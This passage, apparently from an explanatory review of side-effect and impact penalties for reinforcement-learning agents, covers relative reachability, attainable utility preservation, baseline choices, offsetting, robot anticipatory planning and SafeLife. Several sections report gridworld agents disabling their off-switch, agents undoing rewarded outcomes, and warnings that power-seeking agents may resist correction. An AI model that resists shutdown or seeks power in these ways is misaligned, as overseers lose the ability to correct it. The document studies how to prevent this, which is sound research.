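The two methods still differ in how they weight the penalty over time. The 2018 version subtracts the full penalty at every step, so an agent that has already done some damage has a reason to finish quickly. In the later version, the discounted weights on all the steps add up to 1 however long the task takes, so the agent no longer has that reason to hurry.

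Krakovna told AXRP that she had written down relative reachability because it seemed to capture impact, and that she was reassured when a derivation from a sequence of tasks led to nearly the same formula. The agreement is a little less surprising because both versions measure options by the steps needed to reach particular states. But the derivation does give a reason for the formula, and it shows that the weights a designer sets on goals represent how likely each task is. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe the approach as roughly a special case of their theorem about agents that learn their true goal later.

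### Where the proof stops

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the filter removes the interference incentive. The agent can't collect the reward for a goal before the reference agent reaches it, so the goal is worth at most γ^n′ to the agent. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets that maximum for every goal at every step. So when there is no task reward, no other policy can do better.

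The proof covers only deterministic worlds, because it relies on the two agents being in the same state, and random events can put them in different states. In one of the paper's examples, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. If our agent does nothing, its vase survives with probability 0.9, and the reference agent's vase independently survives with the same probability. Leaving aside the number of steps, a goal that needs the vase counts only if both vases survive, which has a probability of 0.81. If our agent blocks the person, its own vase always survives and the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

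The comparison should be with the particular course of events that would have happened, in which the person either was or wasn't going to knock over the vase. A simulator allows this because both runs can use the same random seed, the number that determines all the chance events. If the agent does nothing, the vase then survives in both runs or in neither, and the agent gains nothing by blocking the person. Outside a simulator there is no seed to reuse. Krakovna called the shared-seed fix "not very satisfying" and left the stochastic case open.

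Daniel Filan raised a different problem on AXRP, which is that the definition of interference specifies only which policy should be best when there is no task, and doesn't rank the others. An agent with a task will depart from the baseline anyway, and the definition doesn't determine which of those departures are interference. Krakovna agreed, and described the definition as the best precise one she had, but not the final answer.

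### Five gridworlds

The experiments compare the future-task reward, with and without the filter, against a reversibility reward and no extra reward. Sushi is the restaurant above, Vase is a room with a vase on the shortest path, and Box is the box puzzle of Leike and colleagues. The Soko-coin puzzles are based on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. The agent has to collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in its way. It can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't complete the task without irreversible actions.

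The numbers are averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training. They count interference in Sushi and side effects in the other worlds.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, filter, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
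| Future tasks, no filter, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, filter, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Reversibility works in Vase, where the agent can reach the goal without doing anything irreversible. It fails in Box, as the reversibility penalty did in 2018, and in Soko-coin, where the agent loses the whole reversibility reward once it collects a coin, so it takes the quickest route. Its lack of side effects in Sushi means little, because the belt moves whatever the agent does. The starting state is therefore always out of reach, and the reward is always 0 and can't influence the agent.

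The "exact" agents keep a separate value for each state and goal. With the filter, they avoided both side effects and interference in every world they could handle. Their policies matched the optimal ones found by direct calculation, so these results reflect what the reward favours and not luck in training. The agents estimated the baseline from their own experience of taking the no-op, without a perfect simulator, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they hadn't yet tried it.

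The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The "learned" agents replace the table with a small neural network, a universal value function approximator, which takes a state and a goal and estimates how easily the agent can get from one to the other. At each step the network trains on ten goals, drawn from a store of 100 states the agent has come across.

The filter still works with the learned values, cutting interference in Sushi from 0.64 to 0.05. It makes no difference in the other worlds, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The learned agent still causes an average of 0.22 side effects per episode in Box and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle. Its side effects amount to 12 per cent of those caused by an agent with no extra reward in Vase, 22 per cent in Box, 27 per cent with two coins and 35 per cent with three, so the method gets less reliable as the worlds get harder.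 The network had only 30 units in its hidden layers, and a bigger one might do better. But the approach has to rely on approximation in these worlds, and they are still only grid puzzles.

Some reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, had similar reservations at first. According to the *Meta Review* (2020), they were concerned about the gridworlds, the simple rewards and the assumption of determinism, but agreed to accept the paper after the authors replied.

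### Robots that do the next task

A uniform distribution treats every arrangement of the world as an equally likely request, unlike the requests a household would make. Krakovna suggested on the podcast AXRP giving more weight to tasks that are more likely or matter more to people. Robotics researchers have used such tasks, and they have also run the later tasks instead of imagining them.

Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that receives its tasks one at a time. Told to clear the dining table, it can put the plate on the desk, which is quickest, or in the sink, which makes it easier to wash the plate later. Their planner picks the final state that minimises

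cost of the current task + the sum, over every possible next task, of its probability × its cost from that state.

This has the same form as the future-task reward, with a cost in place of γ^n. Computing the second term exactly takes too long while the robot is operating, so a neural network learns beforehand to estimate it.

Dhakal and colleagues simulated a robot moving blocks between coloured regions. They ran 100 sequences of ten tasks in each of 32 worlds, with each task starting where the previous one had ended. A planner that considered only the current task had an average cost of 827.8 per task, which mostly reflects how far the robot travels. The planner that also anticipated later tasks averaged 785.1, about 5 per cent less. In one sequence, the ordinary planner cleared a block out of its way by putting it on the blue region. The next task was to put a different block there, so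 the robot had to move the first one again. This kind of side effect doesn't have to be defined in terms of reachable states, because it appears as extra work in a later task.

The gain depends heavily on the tasks. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) reports a saving of 5.4 per cent in simulated homes, where the robot only moved objects, and 31.5 per cent in a simulated restaurant, where it also served and cleaned. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) extends the method to continuous positions and reports improvements both in simulation and on real robots. In these simulated tests, the planner had learned from the same kinds of tasks it then faced. A robot that is worse at predicting what people will ask for next would probably save less.

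None of these planners compares its result with a baseline, and in one respect they do what the filter is meant to prevent. Dhakal and colleagues also let the robot rearrange the room before it received any task, which lowered the average cost to 735.9, 11 per cent below the ordinary planner's. The 2020 definition counts this as interference, because the robot has no task and departs from doing nothing only to improve its prospects on later ones. If only the robot uses the room, though, the rearrangement is harmless tidying.

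When other agents share the environment, the sum has to include their tasks too. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) simulated a restaurant with a cook, a server and a cleaner, and ran 200 sequences of 30 tasks. Only the cleaner can wash dishes, and interrupting an idle robot to ask for help adds 100 seconds. When each robot counted the expected cost of the next task for all three, the total cost was 20.5 per cent lower than with ordinary planning, and 6.7 per cent lower than when each robot counted only its own next task. A cleaner that counts only its own next task leaves a dirty bowl on a shared counter, since it may never need the bowl again.

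## What should the agent's outcome be compared with?

The restaurant robots only keep the total cost down, so nobody has to work out what would have happened without them. A side-effect penalty, by contrast, needs a baseline. The designer must choose that baseline and decide whether to count every change in what the agent can achieve or only the losses.

Researchers have mostly used three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The whole-episode baseline, which papers usually call the inaction baseline, is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The future-task filter uses this one. AUP uses the stepwise baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

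Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline makes sense if people have already arranged things as they want them. The whole-episode baseline makes sense if they have started processes that will produce what they want. The stepwise baseline allows for people and processes that keep responding to what the agent does.

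### Stopping the clock

A clock's hands move whether or not an agent is present. If the agent is penalized for differences from the starting state, it has a reason to stop the clock.

Krakovna and colleagues tried all three baselines in the sushi restaurant, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means taking the dish away from the diner. With the starting-state baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable-utility penalty scored 0. With either of the other baselines they scored close to 1, because the diner also eats the sushi in those baselines. For this reason, Naiff and Goel (2023) do not consider the starting state further in *Low-impact agency*, their review of these methods.

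### Rescuing a vase and then breaking it

The whole-episode baseline removes the reason to interfere, but it can give the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for doing, which is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues built a small world in which a conveyor belt carries a vase to its end, where the vase falls and breaks. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and leave it alone. But if it had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the unbroken vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it on every remaining step. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

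A simplified version with two states, vase whole and vase broken, shows the size of the incentive to put the vase back. Suppose breaking a rescued vase takes four steps, one to put it back on the belt and three for the belt to carry it to the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the broken state has a reachability of 1 from the baseline, where the vase is already broken, and 0.99⁴, or 0.961, from the rescued state. The relative reachability penalty is half the difference, about 0.02 per step, or 0.30 over 15 steps. If the agent puts the vase back, the penalty shrinks as the vase nears the end of the belt and totals only 0.03. The reduction is small, but the agent already has its reward, so it has no reason to leave the vase alone.

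In the experiment, agents with the discounted version of this penalty put the vase back and scored 0, but agents with a discount factor of 1 did not put it back. A rescued vase can still be broken later, so rescuing it makes no state unreachable and there is no penalty to offset. The drawback is that a penalty with a discount factor of 1 also ignores repairable damage.

### Skipping one step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing for a step leaves it off the belt, so the agent receives no penalty for keeping it whole. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts, and never for doing nothing. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline passed both the vase test and the sushi test.

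This comparison can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later, the vase is still whole and the agent could still take it off, so the agent's options have hardly changed. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest step, so the agent is never penalized for the damage.

Delay also explains why the AUP agent disabled its off-switch in Correction, where the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty for a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. If the agent disables the switch at once, the goal is worth 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with a discount factor γ of 0.996. They value waiting one step at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on its second step. The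 penalty for preventing shutdown is therefore only 1. However, the agent is still running while it waits, so it should receive a reward of 1 for that step, which would make the penalty 0.

The usual remedy is an **inaction rollout**, which compares the two outcomes several steps later. A model of the environment predicts what happens if the agent disables the switch and then does nothing, and what happens if it does nothing from the beginning. If the agent disables the switch, it is still running at the end and the goal is worth 250, whereas if it does nothing, it has shut down and the goal is worth 0. The penalty therefore rises from 1 to 250.

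Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later moment, so they miss any harm that comes after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all future steps. The value k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ) × γ^k, so late effects still count, but less than early ones. Both methods need a model that can predict what happens while the agent does nothing.

### Every change, or only losses?

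Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains, so that an agent is penalized for avoiding its own shutdown. When the agent would otherwise shut down, disabling the switch raises the value of the auxiliary goal from 0 to 250, so a penalty on losses alone would be 0. Losses must count too, so that an agent that would otherwise keep running is penalized for shutting itself down. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. *Attainable Utility Preservation* concedes that in 2018 there was no clear principled reason for penalizing gains, although the results were good. It now argues that doing so often discourages an agent from making life harder for others.

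Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also stop an agent from making changes people would welcome. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job. A penalty on all impact would discourage the agent from doing this, even though it should. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses, since its aim is to punish only harmful effects. By Turner's argument, an agent designed this way would receive no penalty for disabling its off-switch.

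Counting gains also affects offsetting. In the vase world, when the undiscounted penalty counted only losses, the agent had no reason to put the vase back on the belt. When the penalty also counted gains, the agent was penalized for having a whole vase it would otherwise have lost, so it put the vase back.

### Changing one choice at a time

Turner and colleagues tested these choices on their five gridworlds. The one-step AUP agent and the agent with no penalty learned by trial and error, while the other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Each AUP variant changes one part of the design.

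| Agent | Baseline | Counts | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Stepwise, with rollouts | Every change | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One-step AUP | Stepwise, no rollouts | Every change | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state AUP | Starting state | Every change | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction AUP | Whole episode | Every change | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
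| Decrease-only AUP | Stepwise, with rollouts | Losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Whole episode | Losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | None | Nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Most of the failures follow directly from the design. Decrease-only AUP disables the off-switch because doing so causes no loss. Inaction AUP puts the rescued vase back on the belt, and starting-state AUP blocks the pallet. It also disables the off-switch, because the agent was able to disable it at the start, so having done so looks like almost no change.

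Relative reachability fails Correction because it counts only losses, and it fails Offset because it uses the whole-episode baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five worlds if it counted gains as well as losses and used the stepwise baseline, though they did not run that version. If they are right, AUP did better here because it uses the stepwise baseline and counts gains, not because it uses random goals.

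Krakovna and colleagues' experiments support most of that expectation. With the stepwise baseline, an agent penalized using relative reachability passed their sushi, vase and box tests. With the whole-episode baseline, the agent left an off-switch alone when the penalty counted gains in reachability as well as losses, but disabled the switch when it counted only losses. They had no off-switch results for the stepwise baseline because their rollout method assumes a deterministic environment, and the off-switch environment was not deterministic.

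One result conflicts with Turner's. In the off-switch test of Krakovna and colleagues, agents left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting-state baseline. They suggest this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. They also note that the difference between counting gains and counting only losses doesn't carry over to a similar gridworld where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending. Success on the off-switch test therefore depends partly on how the programmer represents shutdown.

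The five worlds also can't show whether the stepwise baseline is the right choice in general. Only Offset tests whether an agent undoes its own actions, and in that world undoing them is always wrong.

### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a case where an agent should undo its own action. The agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

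Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to put flowers in the vase, which has value 1 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks, with no discounting. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized 1 for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door saves the vase, which raises the goal's value by 1 compared with doing nothing.

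| Penalty | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, every change counts | 1 | 2 |
| Stepwise, only losses count | 1 | 1 |
| Whole episode, either way | 1 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door, and it has a reason not to if the measure counts gains. Closing the door takes an extra step, so the agent leaves it open even if the two options are otherwise equal. The whole-episode baseline compares the outcome with a house whose door never opened, so the agent closes it.

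*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted on LessWrong under that name, gives an example with worse consequences. A car has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian crossing, and once it has accelerated, it keeps moving by default. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking would probably incur another penalty.

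### Two answers

Turner and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline because it removes the incentive to offset, does not penalize inaction and allows for other people's responses. *Attainable Utility Preservation* calls it probably the right baseline for near-term agents. A footnote addresses the objection that this baseline would penalize an agent driving a car at every step for not crashing. It suggests keeping the stepwise comparison but using a better default policy for the rollouts.

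Krakovna and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline in their earlier paper but now recommend the whole-episode one, because an agent must be able to undo harm it has set in motion. The stepwise baseline rules that out along with harmful offsetting. They would prevent harmful offsetting through the task reward instead. If the agent gets a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is whole, and not just once for the rescue, it loses reward by breaking the vase afterwards. Krakovna argues that the reward should describe what the agent should achieve, including the results that ought to last, and that the penalty should cover everything else.

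Her experience with the vase world supports the view that the original reward was at fault. She told AXRP that in the first version, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off to collect the reward again. She stopped this by changing the world so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward to prevent offsetting. First, states in which the task is complete can still contain side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent seek out those states despite the damage. Second, some tasks have no end point because the agent collects reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing the task has a new reason to resist being switched off.

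Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, added that a task can have too many good consequences to list. If an agent develops a cure for cancer, people live longer and do things they otherwise would not have done, and nobody wants the agent to reverse that. But if it builds a nuclear power plant, it should clean up the pollution. Krakovna agreed that it can be hard to tell which consequences to keep and which to reverse, and had no good answer.

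The whole-episode baseline also gets less useful with time. After a year of work, the world in which the agent never acted may be very different from the present one, and returning to it could do harm. Naiff and Goel point out that other people may by then have made decisions that depend on what the agent did.

### Baselines in between

Several proposals try to combine the strengths of the two baselines. Vika suggests keeping the whole-episode baseline but restarting it whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the vase world, the baseline restarts when the agent rescues the vase, so leaving the vase off the belt becomes the default. On the way to the store, the agent gets no reward until it arrives, so it still has a reason to close the door. The method works only if the agent is rewarded for finishing the task and not for partial progress. It also needs a rollout at every restart, or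 harm already under way would become part of the new baseline.

Naiff and Goel consider letting the agent choose a plan for a fixed number of steps and comparing it with doing nothing for the same number of steps. Within that window, the agent can undo its own actions, such as by closing a door it opened, but it has no reason to reverse older changes. The length of the window matters a great deal, because the comparison misses harm that appears after the window ends, and a vase rescued early in the window could still end up back on the belt.

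Lindner and colleagues propose distinguishing good offsetting from bad with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what in the environment. A designer could use the graph to stop the agent from undoing the effects of reaching the goal, while letting it undo everything else. The vase stays whole because the agent rescued it, so the agent must leave it whole, but the agent may close the door because being at the store doesn't cause the door to be open. The method needs a causal graph and a task with a clear goal state, and they left other kinds of task as an open problem.

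All of these proposals still treat doing nothing as the default, which is a poor choice when the agent has to act continuously. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. An agent with the stepwise baseline is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The whole-episode baseline has the same weakness if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. An expert could write a safer default, such as following the road, but would have to spend time doing this for each kind of task. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to act as the default.

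Comparing single runs also works badly in a chaotic world, where even an ordinary step changes the future a great deal. Lindner and colleagues therefore favour Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's idea of comparing the probability of each outcome given the agent's actions with its probability under the default. In the example of the person who knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time, the vase survives with probability 0.9 if the agent does nothing. This matches the baseline, so there is no penalty. If the agent blocks the person, the probability rises to 1, and a measure that counts every change would penalise the interference. Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put the idea into practice by 2021.

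Every baseline proposed so far has faults. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that there may be no elegant answer, in which case designers would have to "pick something that is not too bad in practice". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes in its survey of related work that doing nothing is still the usual baseline.

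For now, the best choice depends on the job. For a short errand with a clear result, the whole-episode baseline is better, provided the reward covers the result that should last. For an agent that works for months among people who adapt to it, the stepwise baseline is easier to defend, but somebody else has to make sure that the agent deals with the later effects of its own actions, such as by closing a door it has opened.

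## Why would random goals protect the goal people care about?

Whatever baseline a designer picks, attainable utility preservation (AUP) scores an action by its effect on goals that nobody has. In his thesis, Turner expresses the hope that this also protects the correct goal.

The hope is that random goals will protect the one people care about because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to change together. Turner and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that reading their paper takes time away from woodworking, and that someone who has gone hiking can't get to the airport as quickly. Spilled paint in a factory gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. On AXRP, Turner gave the extreme cases of an agent that dies, which can't achieve anything, and an agent that gets faster, which can probably achieve most things better.

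The hypothesis is that the attainable utilities of different goals generally rise and fall together. If it's true, an agent that keeps its attainable utility steady for a few random goals will usually keep it steady for the correct goal too, even though nobody has written that goal down. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why the utilities would move together.

### Counting the goals that lose

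The six-state kitchen shows where the link could come from. A random goal gives each state a number between 0 and 1. If the agent has plenty of time, the most it can earn per step for that goal is close to the highest number among the states it can still reach.

From the start, the agent can reach all six states. If it wedges the crate in the corner, it can reach only two, one with the egg whole and one with it broken. For two-thirds of random goals, the state with the highest number is one of the four it can no longer reach. If the agent breaks the egg instead, it can no longer reach the state with the highest number for half of all random goals.

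Hardly any goal gains from either action. The agent could already wedge the crate, so whatever it can achieve afterwards it could also have achieved before, at most a step later. An action that only closes off options can make some goals much harder to achieve, but it can't make others much easier. This is also why a handful of random goals can be enough in a small world. When the crate is wedged, the chance that none of five random goals loses its best state is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. For the broken egg it is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

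For actions that the agent can undo, Turner and colleagues proved a firmer result in 2020. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other, with certainty, in at most k steps, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then for every goal, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

The proof is that from the worse state, the agent can reach the better one in at most k steps, earning at least 0 on the way, and then collect the better state's full value, discounted by γ^k. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, the attainable utility of a goal can be as high as 250. An action the agent can undo in one step changes that utility by at most 1, and one that takes ten steps to undo changes it by at most about 9.8.

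This bound covers every goal, including the correct one. An agent that takes only easily reversible actions therefore can't do much harm to the correct goal, whatever it is. But most useful tasks involve some irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs, and the bound doesn't help with those. Protection then depends on whether the random goals can be used to tell serious changes from harmless ones.

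### What would break the link

The hypothesis can fail in a world where every choice closes some options and opens others. Turner's example on AXRP is an agent that must keep moving down a branching tree, where each step rules out every branch it didn't take. If the two branches ahead lead to equally many outcomes, about half of all random goals do better on the left and half on the right, so random goals give no information about which branch people would want.

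If one branch leads to many more outcomes than another, most random goals can be better achieved there. Turner and others later proved a version of this, under certain symmetry conditions, in work on why agents with very different goals tend to keep their options open. But the goal people care about may be an exception. Turner expects methods of this kind to have "a lot of trouble" when an agent must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on the true goal.

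Random goals also don't reflect how much a change matters to people. If the vase can be whole or broken and a floor tile can be clean or scratched, breaking the vase and scratching the tile each halve the number of states the agent can reach. With goals that assign a random number to every complete state, both kinds of damage get the same penalty on average.

The average loss also shrinks as the world grows. When the agent can reach n states, the highest of n random numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. Breaking the egg in the kitchen cuts n from six to three and the average from 0.86 to 0.75. In a world with 2,000 reachable states, losing half of them lowers the average by only 0.0005, because the remaining thousand almost certainly include one that is nearly as good. So for an agent with plenty of time, losing any one object would barely lower the average.

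Daniel Filan raised a similar worry on AXRP about the level of detail at which goals describe the world. People care about the temperature and pressure of the air in a room but not about the positions of its molecules, so random goals about those positions would be a poor guide to human concerns. Turner replied that the auxiliary goals should be of a similar type to useful human goals, which deal with objects and their features. He suggested writing them in the same format as the task reward.

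AUP's main attraction is that the designer doesn't have to say what matters, but on this view the designer still has to choose the right kind of description. Even with a good description, the score measures what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do.

### An agent that learns its goal late

In 2022, Turner and colleagues stated this hope as a precise problem. A human and an agent are in the same world. The human knows the true reward function, while the agent knows only how likely each possible one is. At some step t, which the agent can't influence, the human reveals the true function, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as it can. The problem is how the agent should act until then.

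They compare the agent to an Uber driver between customers, who can wait close to many likely pick-up points, and to an empty restaurant, which should be ready for a range of orders by the time customers arrive.

The answer uses a measure of how good a state is for goals in general, which they call POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over all possible reward functions R, of [attainable utility of R at s − R(s)].

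Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current step, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front rescales the result so that rewards between 0 and 1 give a POWER between 0 and 1. In the kitchen, with uniformly random goals and a discount factor close to 1, POWER is the highest reward among the reachable states, averaged over the goals as calculated earlier. An untouched kitchen has a POWER of 0.86. Once the omelette is made, POWER is 0.75 if the crate stands on the left and 0.5 if the crate is wedged in the corner.

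Write R̄(s) for the average reward that the possible reward functions give to state s, and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through. The theorem then gives the total reward the agent can expect, multiplied by 1 − γ, as the sum of two parts:

(1 − γ) × the average of [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)]

\+ the average of [γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t)].

Both averages run over the possible values of t and any chance events along the way. The first part is the reward the agent collects before it learns the goal. Since it doesn't yet know which reward function is the true one, the reward it expects in any state is the average reward there. The second part is what it collects afterwards. Once the human reveals a reward function, the agent collects that function's attainable utility from its current state. Before then, the utility it expects is the average attainable utility of that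 state, which POWER measures.

The best policy balances the two parts. Suppose the robot in the kitchen has a discount factor of 0.996 and learns its true goal at step 10, after making the omelette. The corner route saves two steps. If each step is worth 1 point, this adds 2 × (1 − 0.996) = 0.008 to the first part. Wedging the crate lowers POWER by 0.25, which lowers the second part by about 0.24, so the left route is better by a wide margin.

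If the human never reveals the goal, the POWER part vanishes and the agent should maximise the average reward. If every state has the same average reward, as with uniformly random goals, the average-reward part is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent should spend the whole waiting time increasing its POWER.

The problem becomes much easier to solve if the human has the same chance p of revealing the goal at every step. Planning with hidden information is very hard in general, but in this case the agent can treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

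(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × the average attainable utility at s

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Relative to the average reward, the weight on attainable utility is p/(1 − p), which gives a meaning to a number that designers otherwise set by trial and error. If the designer expects to correct the agent after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. If the correction will take a hundred steps on average, the weight is 1/99. An agent that has to wait longer for its true goal should pay more attention to the reward it has.

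This looks like AUP, but Turner and colleagues didn't derive AUP or any other existing method from it. The theorem rewards an agent for gaining ability, whereas AUP penalises gains. Gains do no harm in the model because the human always manages to reveal the goal, but they warn that a real agent that seeks POWER may prevent people from correcting it. The theorem also doesn't settle the choice of baseline, which they call "more of an art than a science". A designer can subtract the value of any default course of action, and since the agent can't affect that value, its best policy stays the same.

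The theorem does not prove the correlation hypothesis either. It averages over a distribution of goals that people might turn out to have, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify. AUP uses random goals instead. That works only if behaviour that is good for random goals is also good for the goals people are likely to have, and Turner and colleagues left this for others to prove.

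### A thousand goals the agent had never seen

The theorem does provide a way to test the hypothesis. The delayed specification score grades an agent that acts for ten steps without knowing a reward function R and then switches to the best possible policy for it:

score = the discounted reward from R over the first ten steps + γ¹⁰ × the attainable utility of R at s₁₀.

With a discount factor of 0.996 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first ten steps can add at most about 9.8 points to the score, while later steps can add about 240. The score therefore depends mostly on the situation the agent is in by step 10.

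Turner and colleagues used two of the gridworlds from 2019: Options, in which the agent can wedge a box in a corner, and Damage, in which it can bump into a pacing person. They compared an AUP agent, which had 20 random auxiliary functions, with an ordinary agent that followed the best policy for the task reward alone. They scored both agents on 1,000 new random reward functions.

They also scored the agents on the intended goal and its exact reverse. The intended goal gives 1 point for being on the goal square and −2 for having caused the side effect, so its reverse rewards the side effect. The table gives the AUP agent's results relative to the ordinary agent's.

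| | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals on which the AUP agent scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Median difference on random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Average difference on random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Difference on the intended goal | 472 | 495 |
| Difference on the reversed goal | −2 | −20 |

The Options result fits the hypothesis. By keeping 20 random goals achievable, the agent improved its prospects for most of the others, typically by about 4 per cent of the maximum score. In Damage, avoiding the person made no difference to the typical random goal. The average gain was slightly positive only because a few goals gained a lot.

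Turner and colleagues wrote that they were unsure why the two worlds differ. One possible reason is that contact removes the person from the grid. While the person paces, the state changes at every step, so an agent can't stay in a state that a goal scores highly. Once the person is gone, the agent can stay on its best square. The collision destroys many states but makes the remaining ones easier to keep, and for a random goal these two effects could roughly cancel out. If so, random goals are a poor guide to harm whenever the harmed thing moves by itself, as people do. The AUP agent would still have had a reason to avoid the person, because its penalty adds up the size of the change for each goal, so one goal's gain doesn't cancel another's loss.

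AUP was designed to pass these tests, so the large differences on the intended goal are expected. The results on the reversed goal are more informative. An agent that hasn't caused the side effect can still cause it later, if someone turns out to want that. In Damage, the AUP agent lost 20 points, about the same as forgoing 2 points a step for ten steps. But once the ordinary agent had wedged the box or hit the person, it could never satisfy the intended goal.

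Apart from the intended goal and its reverse, though, the test goals came from the same uniform distribution as the auxiliary goals, so the experiment shows how well 20 random goals stand in for other random goals. Each world includes only one goal that a person might have, and the researchers wrote it around the side effect they were testing for.

### A game with billions of states

Gridworlds such as Options each have a few dozen states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Some patterns stay still, while others grow, move or collapse, so a small disturbance can have large effects later.

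SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Depending on the level, it also adds walls, movable crates, cells that the agent can't remove directly, and an exit. Cells next to the agent neither come to life nor die, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. Some tasks reward the agent for removing red cells, and others for growing grey cells on blue squares. Green cells don't affect the reward, so an agent that only maximizes reward often destroys them.

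The side-effect score measures the damage to the green cells. It is the Wasserstein distance (or earth mover's distance) between their arrangement at the end of the episode and the arrangement that would have developed over the same number of steps without the agent. This distance is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. An agent that leaves the green cells alone scores 0, and each pattern it disturbs typically adds about 4.

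The score measures how much the world has changed, not which goals are still achievable. This makes it a useful check on the hypothesis, because it represents something people might care about that the agent's penalty leaves out. A successful AUP agent would protect the green cells without any information that they matter.

### One learned goal

In the small worlds, Turner and colleagues gave every state its own random reward. In SafeLife, this would leave an agent with billions of unrelated numbers to learn, so in 2020 they built a simpler auxiliary goal. They collected images of the screen while an agent moved around at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it, to compress each image into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward.

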